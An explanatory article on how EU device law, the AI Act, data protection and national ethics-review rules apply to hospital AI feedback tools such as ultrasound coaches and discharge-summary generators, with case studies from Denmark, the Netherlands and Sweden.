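# Ethics review, device rules and research exemptions for AI feedback tools in European hospitals

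## What AI feedback tools are and who reviews them

An AI feedback tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to give hospital staff an assessment of a patient, an image, a document or their own work. Examples include a program that marks a suspicious area on a scan and one that alerts a trainee when an ultrasound image is too dark to use. European hospitals buy, build and study such tools, and the rules differ for each activity.

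The rules for AI feedback tools come mainly from three EU regulations. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers products with a medical purpose, including software. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they carry. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. None of them has a category called "AI feedback tool", so a hospital has to work out which rules apply from what the tool does and how staff will use it. A fourth set of rules, largely in national law, governs ethics review of research.

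### Feedback on a patient, a document or a clinician

The most familiar tools give feedback on a patient or a scan. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a Swedish study in which physicians examine patients by ultrasound with AI support. The researchers measure whether the support makes physicians more confident in their diagnoses, and how well the assessments match the findings of surgery or at least nine months of follow-up.

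Other tools check documents. A language model might read a draft discharge letter and warn the doctor that the medication list is missing or contradicts the notes. The feedback is about the text, but an error in the text can reach the patient.

A third group of tools assesses the clinician. *Development of a Deep Learning–Based Feedback Model to Assist Medical Students*, a study from Hong Kong, trained a model on 2,807 stored kidney scans to give students feedback on the images they acquire. A radiologist had sorted the scans by quality, marking down images with artefacts or the wrong brightness.

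The groups overlap because the same output can teach one user and help another check a patient's record. Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, describe a system they tried at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. It checks whether an ultrasound image shows a "standard plane", one of the set views of the fetal head, stomach or thigh bone that staff use to estimate the baby's weight. Four medical students used it as a coach while scanning two volunteer patients, and two others scanned them without it. An obstetrician who tried it took screenshots, went through the model's explanations afterwards and picked the best images for reporting.

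Official records show the same ambiguity. Veeva's *Artificial intelligence support in novices decision making for assessing ultrasound fetal weight*, a registry entry for a randomised trial of this kind of feedback, lists the AI feedback as a "behavioral" treatment and the trial's primary purpose as "diagnostic". A tool described as a quality check can still need regulatory approval. The first product from the Danish developer Prenaital checks the quality of ultrasound examinations and was awaiting regulatory approval, according to Technical University Hospital of Greater Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence detects significantly more high-risk pregnancies*.

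Sorting these tools by the subject of their feedback is only a first step, because much of the law depends on a tool's intended purpose. This is the use the maker states in the label, instructions, promotional material or technical file, and it largely determines whether the tool is a medical device.

### Four reviewing bodies

An ethics committee decides, before a study starts, whether it treats its participants acceptably. A device authority (a "competent authority" in the MDR) checks whether a medical device is safe and performs as its maker intends. It reviews some studies in advance and supervises products once they are on the market. An AI Act authority checks whether an AI system meets the Act's requirements. It mostly supervises afterwards, but it reviews some tests outside the laboratory in advance. A data protection authority checks whether an organisation uses personal data lawfully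 and protects it. It also acts mostly afterwards, and organisations notify or consult it in particular cases.

A trial may need separate approvals from a medical products agency and an ethics body. The Swedish trial needed both, and received approval from the Medical Products Agency on 15 May 2024 and from the Ethical Review Authority on 29 May. Norway's directorate of health, Helsedirektoratet, similarly tells hospitals that want to try an AI system without CE marking for a medical purpose to apply to both the medical products agency and a regional ethics committee for clinical trials.

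After devices reach the market, regulators continue to supervise them. The Danish Medicines Agency's account of device supervision from 2022 to 2025 describes inspection campaigns aimed at companies it had selected by risk. The AI Act gives its authorities comparable powers. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to a provider's documentation and data sets, corrective measures and penalties, and says that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, an authority that wants source code must give reasons and must first have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

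One office can act as more than one of these four kinds of body. Article 74 makes the existing device authority the default AI Act authority for high-risk AI in medical devices, though a member state may choose another. High-risk systems are those in the categories subject to the Act's main safety duties. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Market surveillance* that the bodies that already supervise medical devices also take on the AI Act tasks unless the legislature decides otherwise.

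### The first decision is often local

Someone inside the hospital usually decides where to send a project before any of these bodies hears of it. A research office judges whether the work looks like research that needs an ethics committee or like a quality improvement project, which aims to improve a local service. The data protection officer advises on the data, but the hospital formally makes the decision and is responsible for the result. This is because the hospital is normally the data controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used. In practice, a project team may treat the officer's advice as the decision.

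In Denmark, much of the oversight can stay local. Aarhus University's *Appendix 1. Overview of agencies who approve health science research projects* lists studies of patient records among those that need no approval from the health research ethics committee, but it directs researchers to local registers. It mentions the national data protection agency only for specific cases, such as processing that also takes place outside the GDPR's territory or publication of data that are not anonymous.

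In the Rigshospitalet paper, Wong and colleagues write that the "Regional Data Protection Authority" approved their project. Denmark's data protection authority is national, so the approval more likely came from the region's own data office.

Local rules can also affect the tool itself. Rigshospitalet required equipment that met particular safety standards, so the team ran its model on a mini PC, which took about 1.2 seconds to process each video frame. A workstation with a graphics card took about 0.3 seconds. The students complained that the display lagged behind the probe. No outside authority was involved in the choice of machine, which affected what the study could learn about the tool.

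### CE marking and notified bodies

Most medical devices need CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, before a company may sell them. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* (2023), makers of devices in class I, the lowest risk class, may generally complete the declaration themselves. For classes IIa, IIb and III, a notified body must first examine the technical documentation and the maker's system for handling incidents. A notified body is a private organisation with official authority to check higher-risk devices. AI products have no risk classes of their own and in principle fall into the same class as similar software without AI.

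The notified body issues the certificate for a CE-marked tool, and the medicines agency supervises the market. It is therefore usually wrong to describe such a tool as "approved by the medicines agency". Helsedirektoratet warns that a device approved or cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration but without CE marking is not legal to use in Norway or the EU.

The CE marking also applies only to a particular use. Helsedirektoratet gives the example of an AI system CE-marked for adult radiology. A hospital that wants to use it on children must test it in a clinical trial and takes on the maker's legal responsibilities. The Danish Medicines Agency does not rule out tools that keep learning while staff use them, but it says a notified body must approve every update that changes their performance and safety.

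### Regulations, national law and guidance

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without being copied into domestic law, as *EU AI Act implementation* points out in its account of Denmark. National law still supplements it. The Danish act on AI, for example, names the supervising authorities, including the Agency for Digital Government and the data protection authority, and sets the penalties. National law also creates ethics committees and defines much of what they review, so a study that needs committee review in one country may not need it in another.

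The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of all member states, endorses guidance documents on how to read the MDR. These are "not legally binding", according to the European Commission's *MDCG endorsed documents and other guidance*, but they set out a common understanding. The cover note of the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law. A hospital that departs from the guidance does not break the law by doing so, but it would have to defend its reading to an authority that probably shares the MDCG's.

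More than one regulation can apply to the same tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that the Act applies to high-risk AI products alongside the product laws that cover them. It also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The AI Act now applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. A revision of the MDR is also pending, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a parliamentary vote was planned for December.

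### What "exempt" can mean

Papers about AI tools often state that a study was "exempt", and the word covers at least four situations.

A project may fall outside a law or a committee's remit. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), which tested a handheld ultrasound probe and an AI model, states that formal review "was not required" because the imaging did not alter patient care. The two researchers still obtained verbal consent and removed identifying details from the data. Their declaration cites no committee's decision, so they appear to have made the judgement themselves. A letter from a committee confirming that it has no jurisdiction would be stronger support for going without review.

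"Exempt" can also mean that someone still reviews a project, but with a shorter form or on a different committee. American rules list categories of exempt research, and a review board or its staff will often confirm that a study fits one. In Denmark, Aarhus University has its own research ethics committee for projects that fall outside the national committee system.

A bioethics committee in Warsaw waived individual written consent when it approved *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment*, a study that ran a commercial AI system on archived scans. This was a waiver rather than an exemption because the committee had the power to require consent and chose not to. A waiver may cover only some of the people in a study. In the Canadian study *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, the novices who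 used the tool gave consent, while the patients they scanned, most of them unconscious, entered the study under a waiver.

A hospital may have legal duties even when a tool needs no authorisation. The AI Act calls a hospital that uses a system under its own authority a "deployer", and whoever develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service a "provider". Article 26 does not require a hospital to get a permit before it uses a high-risk medical tool, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Once the article applies, the hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months as a rule, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. For certain non-device uses, Article 27 also requires a public hospital to assess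 the effect on fundamental rights before the first use and notify the authority of the result, but the hospital does not have to wait for an answer.

Wong and colleagues' ethics statement is hard to interpret for this reason. The regional ethics committee exempted the study from approval, and they give its reference number. They then write that they reported the AI system to "the Danish authorities", who deemed it "exempt from formal approval", but they don't name the authority or the legal ground. The tool may not have been a medical device, or it may have been one but this particular test needed no authorisation. A hospital that wants to copy the set-up would need to know which, because in the second case device law still applies to the tool.

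### An invented example

Later sections apply each set of rules to the following invented case. A public hospital in an EU country builds an ultrasound feedback tool. Its own staff write the software, which has no CE marking, and the hospital does not sell it. The tool has five versions, which use much the same model but differ in who sees the output and what they can do with it.

- Version 1 runs on stored scans. Researchers compare its answers with the diagnoses already in the patients' records.
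- Version 2 runs live during examinations, but the software hides its output from everyone giving care. This is silent-mode testing. A real study comes close: Tundra Space's *A Prospective Silent Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Weight Estimation* describes a plan to enrol 283 women and send their pseudonymised scans to the Technical University of Denmark for analysis. Its organisers registered it as observational.
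- Version 3 shows clinicians a likely diagnosis while they examine patients in a trial.
- Version 4 gives no diagnosis. It scores how well trainees hold the probe, find the right view and set the image.
- Version 5 is the diagnostic tool from Version 3 after the trial has ended. The clinicians have come to rely on it, and the hospital leaves it switched on.

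## When feedback software counts as a medical device

The MDR covers an AI feedback tool if the tool is a medical device or an accessory to one. Article 2(1) defines a medical device as an article, expressly including software, that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose in human beings. The purposes most relevant here are "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Others include diagnosing and treating injuries and investigating a physiological process. The directive that preceded the MDR did not mention prediction or prognosis, so software that estimates a patient's risk of getting worse now fits the definition more easily.

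Article 2(12) takes the intended purpose from the label, the instructions, promotional material and the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's assessment of the evidence that the device works. The Danish Medicines Agency explains in its FAQ on AI that the intended purpose determines whether software is a device, whatever the medium or material. A simple decision tree and a neural network that do the same job for the same patients therefore have the same status.

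The risk of harm does not affect whether software counts as a medical device. A staff-planning program that leaves a ward short of nurses could hurt patients, but it falls outside the MDR because it has no medical purpose. The maker considers risk later, when assigning a device to a class.

### Five questions from the EU guidance

The usual test is a series of five questions for manufacturers, set out in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a revision of the 2019 edition. According to Sideri's *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU* (2025), the core principles did not change, but the new edition expressly covers AI software and has more examples.

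1. Is the product software? The guidance defines software as a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. Every AI feedback tool meets this definition.
2. Does it serve another device? An accessory is a product that its maker intends for use with particular medical devices, either to enable their intended use or to assist their medical function "specifically and directly". Other software drives or influences the use of a piece of medical hardware, sometimes through the person operating it. The MDR covers both kinds, even if the software has no medical purpose of its own.
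3. Does it do more than store, archive, transmit or simply retrieve data? Finding a record by its date or patient number is simple search. A natural-language search that contributes to a medical purpose is more than that.
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Software that only aggregates population data, or that serves only epidemiological studies, does not.
5. Is the purpose one of those in Article 2(1)? Software that analyses, creates or modifies medical information may be a device if a medical purpose governs that work. Sharpening an image to support a decision can qualify, while altering its appearance for cosmetic reasons normally does not.

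The guidance applies the fourth question to a program that tracks a laboratory's test volumes, turnaround times and quality control. The program analyses data, and patients presumably benefit from a better-run laboratory, but it falls outside the MDR because its output is about the laboratory rather than any individual patient. Many tools that give feedback on staff or departments are similar.

### The Snitem ruling

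The leading case on medical software began when Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged a French decree that required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. They argued that some of this software already carried the CE marking and that France could not add a further requirement. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, but does not itself act in or on the body.

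In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device even if it does not act directly on the human body. The judges reasoned that EU legislators had focused on the purpose of software, not on how its effect reaches the body. Requiring direct action would have excluded much of the software that the legislators had deliberately included. An AI tool that only displays text on a screen can therefore be a medical device.

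The judgment also limits the definition to software whose maker intends it for a specifically medical purpose, so use in a medical setting is not enough. The Court of Justice excluded software that only archives, collects or transmits data, only names the generic version of a drug, or repeats the contraindications in the drug maker's instructions. An alert that a particular patient's kidneys are too weak for the planned dose is therefore a device function, while a general warning that the drug is unsafe in kidney failure is reference material.

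If a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition of a medical device need CE marking. This matters for hospitals because vendors often add AI functions to electronic record systems that are not themselves devices. The maker must identify the boundaries between modules and, under the 2025 guidance, show that the whole configuration is safe. The court was interpreting the old directive, but the MDR also focuses on the medical purpose the maker intends.

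### Rule 11 and the risk classes

Rule 11 of the MDR assigns most medical software to a risk class. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

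Very little medical device software falls into class I, because the Medical Device Coordination Group considers that providing information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is characteristic of such software in general. Its few class I examples include an app that helps users conceive by tracking fertility, and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. A feedback tool that suggests a diagnosis is unlike either example, so it will need assessment by a notified body.

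Read literally, Rule 11 could push a great deal of diagnostic software into class III, since many missed diseases can kill. The guidance narrows the rule to harm that is reasonably likely to follow from a decision based on incorrect information. It also offers an illustrative table, which leaves class I out:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
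|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment is in class III. A program that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb. Software that ranks chemotherapy options is in class IIa because it only informs the doctor's choice, even though cancer is a critical disease.

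The European Commission proposed a new wording of Rule 11 in December 2025, but its effect is disputed. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) presents the change as lowering the class of some software. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the new text largely confirms that almost all medical device software belongs in class IIa or above. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has backed the wider reform with changes. Until the new wording becomes law, hospitals have to work with the existing rule.

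### Hard cases

Software that scores scan quality may or may not count as a device, depending on how the score is used. If a department grades last month's images to find which rooms produce poor scans, the software resembles the laboratory program and is probably not a device. If the score appears during the examination and shows the operator whether an image is good enough to measure, the software may assist the scanner's medical function and count as an accessory. The guidance treats quality controls built into laboratory equipment as software that influences the use of a device. This reading is consistent with Prenaital's quality checker having needed regulatory approval.

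Whether software that only summarises a patient's record is a medical device is more contested. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has published examples for "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. UK device law is separate from the MDR, so the examples are only a comparison. In one example, reproduced in Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, a tool summarises a consultation for a clinician to review and correct, and makes no clinical suggestions. The MHRA does not regard it as a medical device.

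Adding a suggested diagnosis makes a summary tool a medical device. The British examples of devices include a summary tool with optional "generated insights" that propose diagnoses or treatments, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The EU guidance also treats software as a device if it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. A checker for discharge letters can likewise become a device if it warns that two of the listed drugs interact, which is the function at issue in Snitem. A reminder that the medication section is empty is close to proofreading.

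A general chatbot is not a medical device merely because doctors ask it clinical questions. The Snitem judgment repeats the principle that general-purpose software stays outside the definition when people use it in healthcare, and a doctor's private use does not change the maker's stated purpose. The position changes if the company promotes the chatbot for diagnosis, or if a hospital builds the model into its own program that proposes diagnoses for ward patients. In the second case, the hospital has given the program a medical purpose and may have to follow the rules for in-house devices. *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2026) points to the shift from general-purpose language models to specialised medical ones such as MedGemma. A developer that trains and presents a model for medical work will find it harder to call its purpose general.

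A skill score for trainees has an educational purpose, which Article 2(1) of the MDR does not list. If the trainees practise on a mannequin or a healthy volunteer, the software does nothing for an individual patient. Live coaching during a real examination is less clear. A prompt to tilt the probe or change the brightness influences how someone uses the scanner, and the hospital may rely on the resulting images for that patient's care. The MDR could then apply even though the developer considers the tool teaching software. The AI Act has separate rules on scoring staff.

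### The Groningen discharge summaries

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a documentation tool at the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool drafts the part of a discharge letter that describes the patient's stay. Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt instructed the model to prioritise clinically relevant information, leave out routine details and avoid unsupported inferences.

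The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in one week of April 2025, and 300 of them had a finalised letter by a physician. The researchers excluded eight cases, six of them because the tool failed to generate a summary. That left 292 pairs from 16 departments, each with a physician's summary and an unedited summary by the model. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without being told who or what had written each summary. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 and said whether they would trust the summary for routine clinical use.

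The physicians' and the model's summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The physicians' summaries scored higher for completeness (a median of 5.0 against 4.5) and the model's for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5), while correctness did not differ significantly. Trust ratings differed more. Both raters trusted the physician's summary in 279 cases (95.5%) and the model's in 249 (85.3%). Both rejected the model's summary in nine cases and the physician's in none. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Of these, ten omitted parts of the clinical course, nine omitted the management plan and five omitted medication details.

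The raters reported no invented information, but they could not see the full patient record, so they would have struggled to catch a plausible error unless it contradicted the physician's version. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, which makes small differences hard to detect.

Mehri and colleagues state that the system was a "documentation support tool", not intended for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, and therefore not a medical device under European rules. Four of the five questions in the guidance do not support that conclusion. The tool is software, it serves no other device, it selects and rewrites clinical information rather than just storing or retrieving it, and it produces output for one patient at a time. Their conclusion depends entirely on the last question, whether the tool's purpose is medical.

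There is a reasonable case for their answer. The tool makes no recommendations, and clinicians must review and edit the draft in the version now in routine use. It is therefore much like the British example of a summary tool that is not a device. Missing medication details could harm a patient, but the risk of harm does not decide whether software qualifies as a medical device.

The case against the view that the tool is not a medical device starts with the purpose of a discharge letter, which is to help the next doctor continue the patient's care. The researchers themselves defined trust as confidence in relying on the summary for safe handover. They also judged the tool by a narrower standard than the legal definition. They considered diagnostic and therapeutic decisions, which Rule 11 uses to set a device's class, but the definition in Article 2(1) also covers monitoring, prediction and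 prognosis. Finally, the purpose that counts is the manufacturer's, but the ethics statement describes how the hospital deployed the system and cites none of Epic's instructions or marketing.

A Swedish inspection weakens the "documentation only" argument. In early 2026 Sweden's Medical Products Agency examined an AI scribe that its maker, Tandem Health, had placed in class I. *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) is Tandem Health's summary of the preliminary report, and the company acknowledges that it is not neutral. The agency concluded that the product belonged at least in class IIa, because clinicians use the finished notes to make later decisions about care, even if they make no decision during the consultation. Tandem Health obtained class IIa certification in May 2026.

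The Swedish finding does not settle the Groningen question. Tandem's product was already on the market as a medical device, so the dispute was mainly about its class. The product also turned conversations into new notes, while Epic's tool condenses notes that staff have already written. But the agency's reasoning about later care applies at least as well to a discharge summary as to a consultation note. The Groningen conclusion is defensible, but a hospital should read the supplier's stated purpose before copying it.

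### Can a maker write its way out?

If status depends on the maker's stated purpose, a company could seemingly avoid the MDR by wording that purpose carefully. Taylor Wessing (2018), a law firm commenting on Snitem, called the manufacturer's intended purpose the "primary gatekeeper". Experience outside Europe suggests that companies try this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 digital scribes and found device functions in eight. None of the suppliers had registered their software as a device, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead.

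A disclaimer is only one piece of evidence of a product's intended purpose. Article 2(12) also counts the instructions and the company's promotional and sales claims. A sales page that promises earlier diagnosis can outweigh the words "not for diagnostic use" in the manual. Burges Salmon describes a British example in which an ordinary summary tool becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

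Inspectors can also compare what a manufacturer says about its software with the product itself. According to Tandem Health, the Swedish agency reviewed its marketing, instructions and parts of its technical file, watched a live demonstration and ran simulated consultations through the software. The company's risk file listed delayed diagnosis from misinterpreted information as a possible harm. This counted against classifying the software as class I, because software can delay a diagnosis only if its output influences clinical decisions.

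The objection still has some force, because a company that makes consistently modest claims in its manual, website and sales talks may stay outside the MDR even if doctors use the product for more than it claims. Responsibility also shifts when users go beyond the instructions. For medical devices, the Danish Medicines Agency says the manufacturer cannot in principle be held responsible for an incident if the user acted contrary to the instructions. A hospital that uses a tool sold for paperwork to make a diagnosis should expect the supplier to make the same argument.

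### "Research use only"

Some developers label unfinished software "research use only". The MDR has no general exclusion for products with this label. The EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood, excludes research-use-only products unless the maker specifically intends them for diagnostic examination.

A product under study can still be a device under the MDR. The regulation's definitions of placing a device on the market and putting it into service exclude these "investigational devices". The developer can therefore study the product without CE marking, but the study may come under the rules on clinical investigations.

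The label is accurate if researchers run the software on old data and nobody uses the results for care. If the study protocol requires clinicians to read the output before they choose a treatment, the protocol contradicts the label, and an authority is likely to give the protocol more weight.

### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

The hospital in the invented example wrote the software, so it takes the manufacturer's place in the test. The software probably has no label or sales brochure, so an authority would look for its intended purpose in the study protocol, the user guide and whatever the hospital has told its staff about the tool.

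Version 1 analyses stored scans, and its results do not affect any patient. Because the hospital is building a diagnostic tool, it is safer to assume that Version 1 is a device in development. It does not need CE marking yet because nobody has made it available to clinicians as ready for use. If the hospital only wanted to know whether a model can read such images, the software would have no purpose for individual patients and would fall outside the definition of a medical device.

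In Version 2, hiding the output protects patients from errors but does not change what the hospital intends the software to do, so this version is also best treated as a device under development.

Version 3 is plainly a device, because it shows clinicians a likely diagnosis for the patient in front of them. Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa. Under the table in the guidance, a tool that diagnoses a serious condition would be in class IIb, and one that diagnoses a critical condition would be in class III.

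Version 4, the skill score, is probably not a medical device if trainees practise on mannequins or volunteers and the hospital uses the score only for teaching. If the software coaches trainees while they scan patients who need a diagnosis, the hospital should check whether it is an accessory or influences how the scanner is used. Either could be true even if the screen shows no diagnosis.

Version 5 is the same device as Version 3 and belongs to the same class. Once the trial is over, the hospital can no longer rely on the tool's investigational status, so the tool needs either CE marking or the exemption for in-house devices.

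## When an ethics committee must review the project

EU law requires ethics review only for clinical investigations under the MDR and for comparable studies of laboratory tests. For all other projects, national law decides what counts as research and which research a committee must review. CCMO's *Investigators*, a page from the central Dutch committee on research with human subjects, lists the EU regulations for both kinds of study alongside the national statutes that require review before a study starts. The need for review therefore does not depend only on whether a tool is a medical device. A hospital may need review to study software that is not a device, and it can study some devices without going to a committee.

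### The Netherlands: procedures and rules of behaviour

The Dutch Medical Research Involving Human Subjects Act (WMO) applies to medical-scientific research whose participants must undergo procedures or follow rules of behaviour. Anyone who carries out such a study without a committee's approval commits an offence, according to CCMO's *Your research*.

The WMO does not define medical-scientific research, so CCMO offers a definition. The project must aim to answer a question about illness and health, such as how to diagnose or treat a disease, by systematically collecting and analysing data. Its organisers must also intend to contribute medical knowledge that applies beyond the people they study. Comparing two laboratory instruments to see whether a hospital can switch to the cheaper one falls outside the definition, as does work on an MRI scanner's settings, unless the aim is to improve diagnosis.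 A study of whether an AI tool reads scans accurately would usually meet the definition.

The condition about procedures and rules excludes many more AI studies. CCMO interprets it as met only when the participant is physically involved and the study infringes their physical or psychological integrity. Research on existing files is therefore outside the WMO, however sensitive the files are. Taking blood for a study always counts as a procedure, even if a nurse only draws a little extra from a line already in place. Giving one urine sample generally does not count, but giving samples over three weeks does.

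Randomisation alone does not bring a study under the WMO. CCMO gives the example of a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two mattresses to prevent pressure sores. That trial needs no review if the researchers ask nothing else of the patients. Researchers still need participants' permission for studies outside the WMO, according to CCMO's *Research participants and the law*.

### Denmark: an exception for registers that often leaves out scans

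In Denmark, organisers must notify the research ethics committee system of every health research project unless an exception applies. This duty is in section 14 of the Danish act on research ethics committees, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om videnskabsetisk behandling af sundhedsvidenskabelige forskningsprojekter og sundhedsdatavidenskabelige forskningsprojekter*. Section 13 forbids organisers to start a notifiable project without permission. The act defines a health research project as one that involves trials on people or on human material such as tissue and cells.

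The most useful exception for hospitals covers questionnaire studies and register research. Organisers must notify the committee system of these studies only if the project includes human biological material. A survey of doctors about an AI tool therefore needs no committee approval.

Stored scans often do not fall under the same exception. The act has a separate category for "health data science" projects, which use existing or still accumulating sensitive bioinformatic data in a way that could reveal significant unexpected findings about someone's health. A ministerial order, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om anmeldelsespligtige sundhedsvidenskabelige og sundhedsdatavidenskabelige forskningsprojekter* (2020), lists the data projects that organisers must notify, including research on sensitive data derived from diagnostic imaging, whether the images come from earlier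 research or from ordinary patient care. *Research involving human trial subjects and human biological material*, guidance from the Technical University of Denmark, warns its researchers that such projects may need approval from the National Ethics Committee.

This rule matters when a hospital runs a model over thousands of old scans, because the model may mark an unreported tumour in a patient whom the hospital can still identify. Someone then has to decide whether to contact the patient, and the committee may approve the project only if the project has ethically sound procedures for such findings. If a company sponsors research on images from patient records, the committee must also learn the relevant contract terms and what the company pays the researcher.

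Some image projects are harder to classify. A model that only scores the brightness of a scan is unlikely to reveal a disease, so a hospital could argue that the definition does not cover it. The committee would have to decide, because the list of notifiable projects has no exception for image quality.

### Sweden: health data can be enough

In Sweden, research can need ethics review even if nobody examines a patient or changes anyone's care. Section 3 of the *Act Concerning the Ethical Review of Research Involving Humans* (2019) covers research that processes data about criminal offences or sensitive personal data as defined by the GDPR, which includes health data. Research also needs review if it involves a physical intervention or uses a method that aims to affect the participants.

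A project needs ethics review only if it counts as research. According to *FoU fördjupar sig*, guidance from the regional research unit FoU i Sörmland, the Swedish definition of research includes scientific work done to gain new knowledge and "development work on a scientific basis". A hospital that builds and tests its own model therefore cannot safely argue that it was only developing software.

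Sweden has recently narrowed its requirements for ethics review. In *Vissa etikprövningsfrågor m.m* (2007), the Swedish government (Regeringen) proposed extending review to all research that uses sensitive data. An amendment published in June 2026 in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official series of statutes, exempts some of this research if the risk to participants' health, safety and privacy is slight. At least one of the exemptions depends on consent. The research institution must assess each project itself and document any decision that a project needs no review. The draft bill still allowed institutions to apply for voluntary review, according to *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor* (2026), an opinion from Lagrådet, the council that checks Swedish bills.

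A companion act, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2012:741) om behandling av personuppgifter* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Hospitals should check when the exemptions start before relying on them.

### The UK, Germany, France and Norway

The UK separates research from service evaluation and clinical audit. An audit measures care against a set standard, and a service evaluation describes how well an existing service works. Neither needs review by an NHS research ethics committee. The Health Research Authority's decision tool has three questions: whether the study randomises participants, whether its protocol departs from accepted standards of care, and whether the organisers want generalisable findings. Answering yes to any of them points to research.

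Germany's model professional code for doctors requires them to seek an ethics committee's advice before doing research that interferes with a person's physical or mental integrity, or that uses identifiable data or body material. French law requires a committee's favourable opinion for research "involving the human person", including observational studies. Research that only reuses existing data follows a separate data protection route.

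In Norway, a project needs approval from a regional ethics committee if it seeks new generalisable health knowledge, but not if it aims to improve local practice, according to *Forskningsprosjekt eller kvalitetssikring?* (2026), guidance from the national clinical research network, NorCRIN. In June 2025 parliament voted to exempt studies that use only data from health registers, but the change was not yet in force in January 2026.

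### One pathology trial under three laws

CONFIDENT-B, a trial at the University Medical Center Utrecht, shows how much countries can differ on when a project needs ethics review. It tested software that helps pathologists find breast cancer cells in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which fluid drains from a tumour. If pathologists see no cancer on ordinary slides, Dutch guidelines prescribe extra antibody stains, which cost about €25 each. The researchers wanted to know whether the software would reduce the need for these stains.

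*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on 190 specimens from 182 patients. From September 2022 to May 2023, the laboratory switched every two weeks between working with and without the software, a CE-marked product from Visiopharm. It assessed 100 specimens with AI and 90 without.

When cancer was present, the pathologists needed the stains to find it in 10 of 25 cases with AI and 15 of 34 without. This difference could be due to chance (relative risk 0.91). It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases, which differed between the two groups (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88).

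Van Dooijeweert and colleagues state that the trial was outside the WMO and did not need ethics approval because the patients underwent no procedures and had to follow no rules. They give a different reason for why it did not need registration, which is that its subjects were the pathologists, whose performance it measured.

The researchers write that the ethics committee, MREC NedMec, "waived the need for ethical approval", but by their own account the trial was exempt. In *Is review required?*, MREC NedMec offers researchers a form for this situation, which it uses to assess only whether the WMO applies.

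The same trial would probably have needed review in Denmark and Sweden:

| Country | Main trigger for review | Likely answer for CONFIDENT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Medical research in which people undergo procedures or must follow rules | No review, because the patients did neither |
| Denmark | Health research, except most questionnaire and register studies | Probably review, because the project involved patients' tissue |
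| Sweden | Research on health data, or research that intervenes physically or aims to affect participants | Review, unless an exemption under the 2026 amendment applies |

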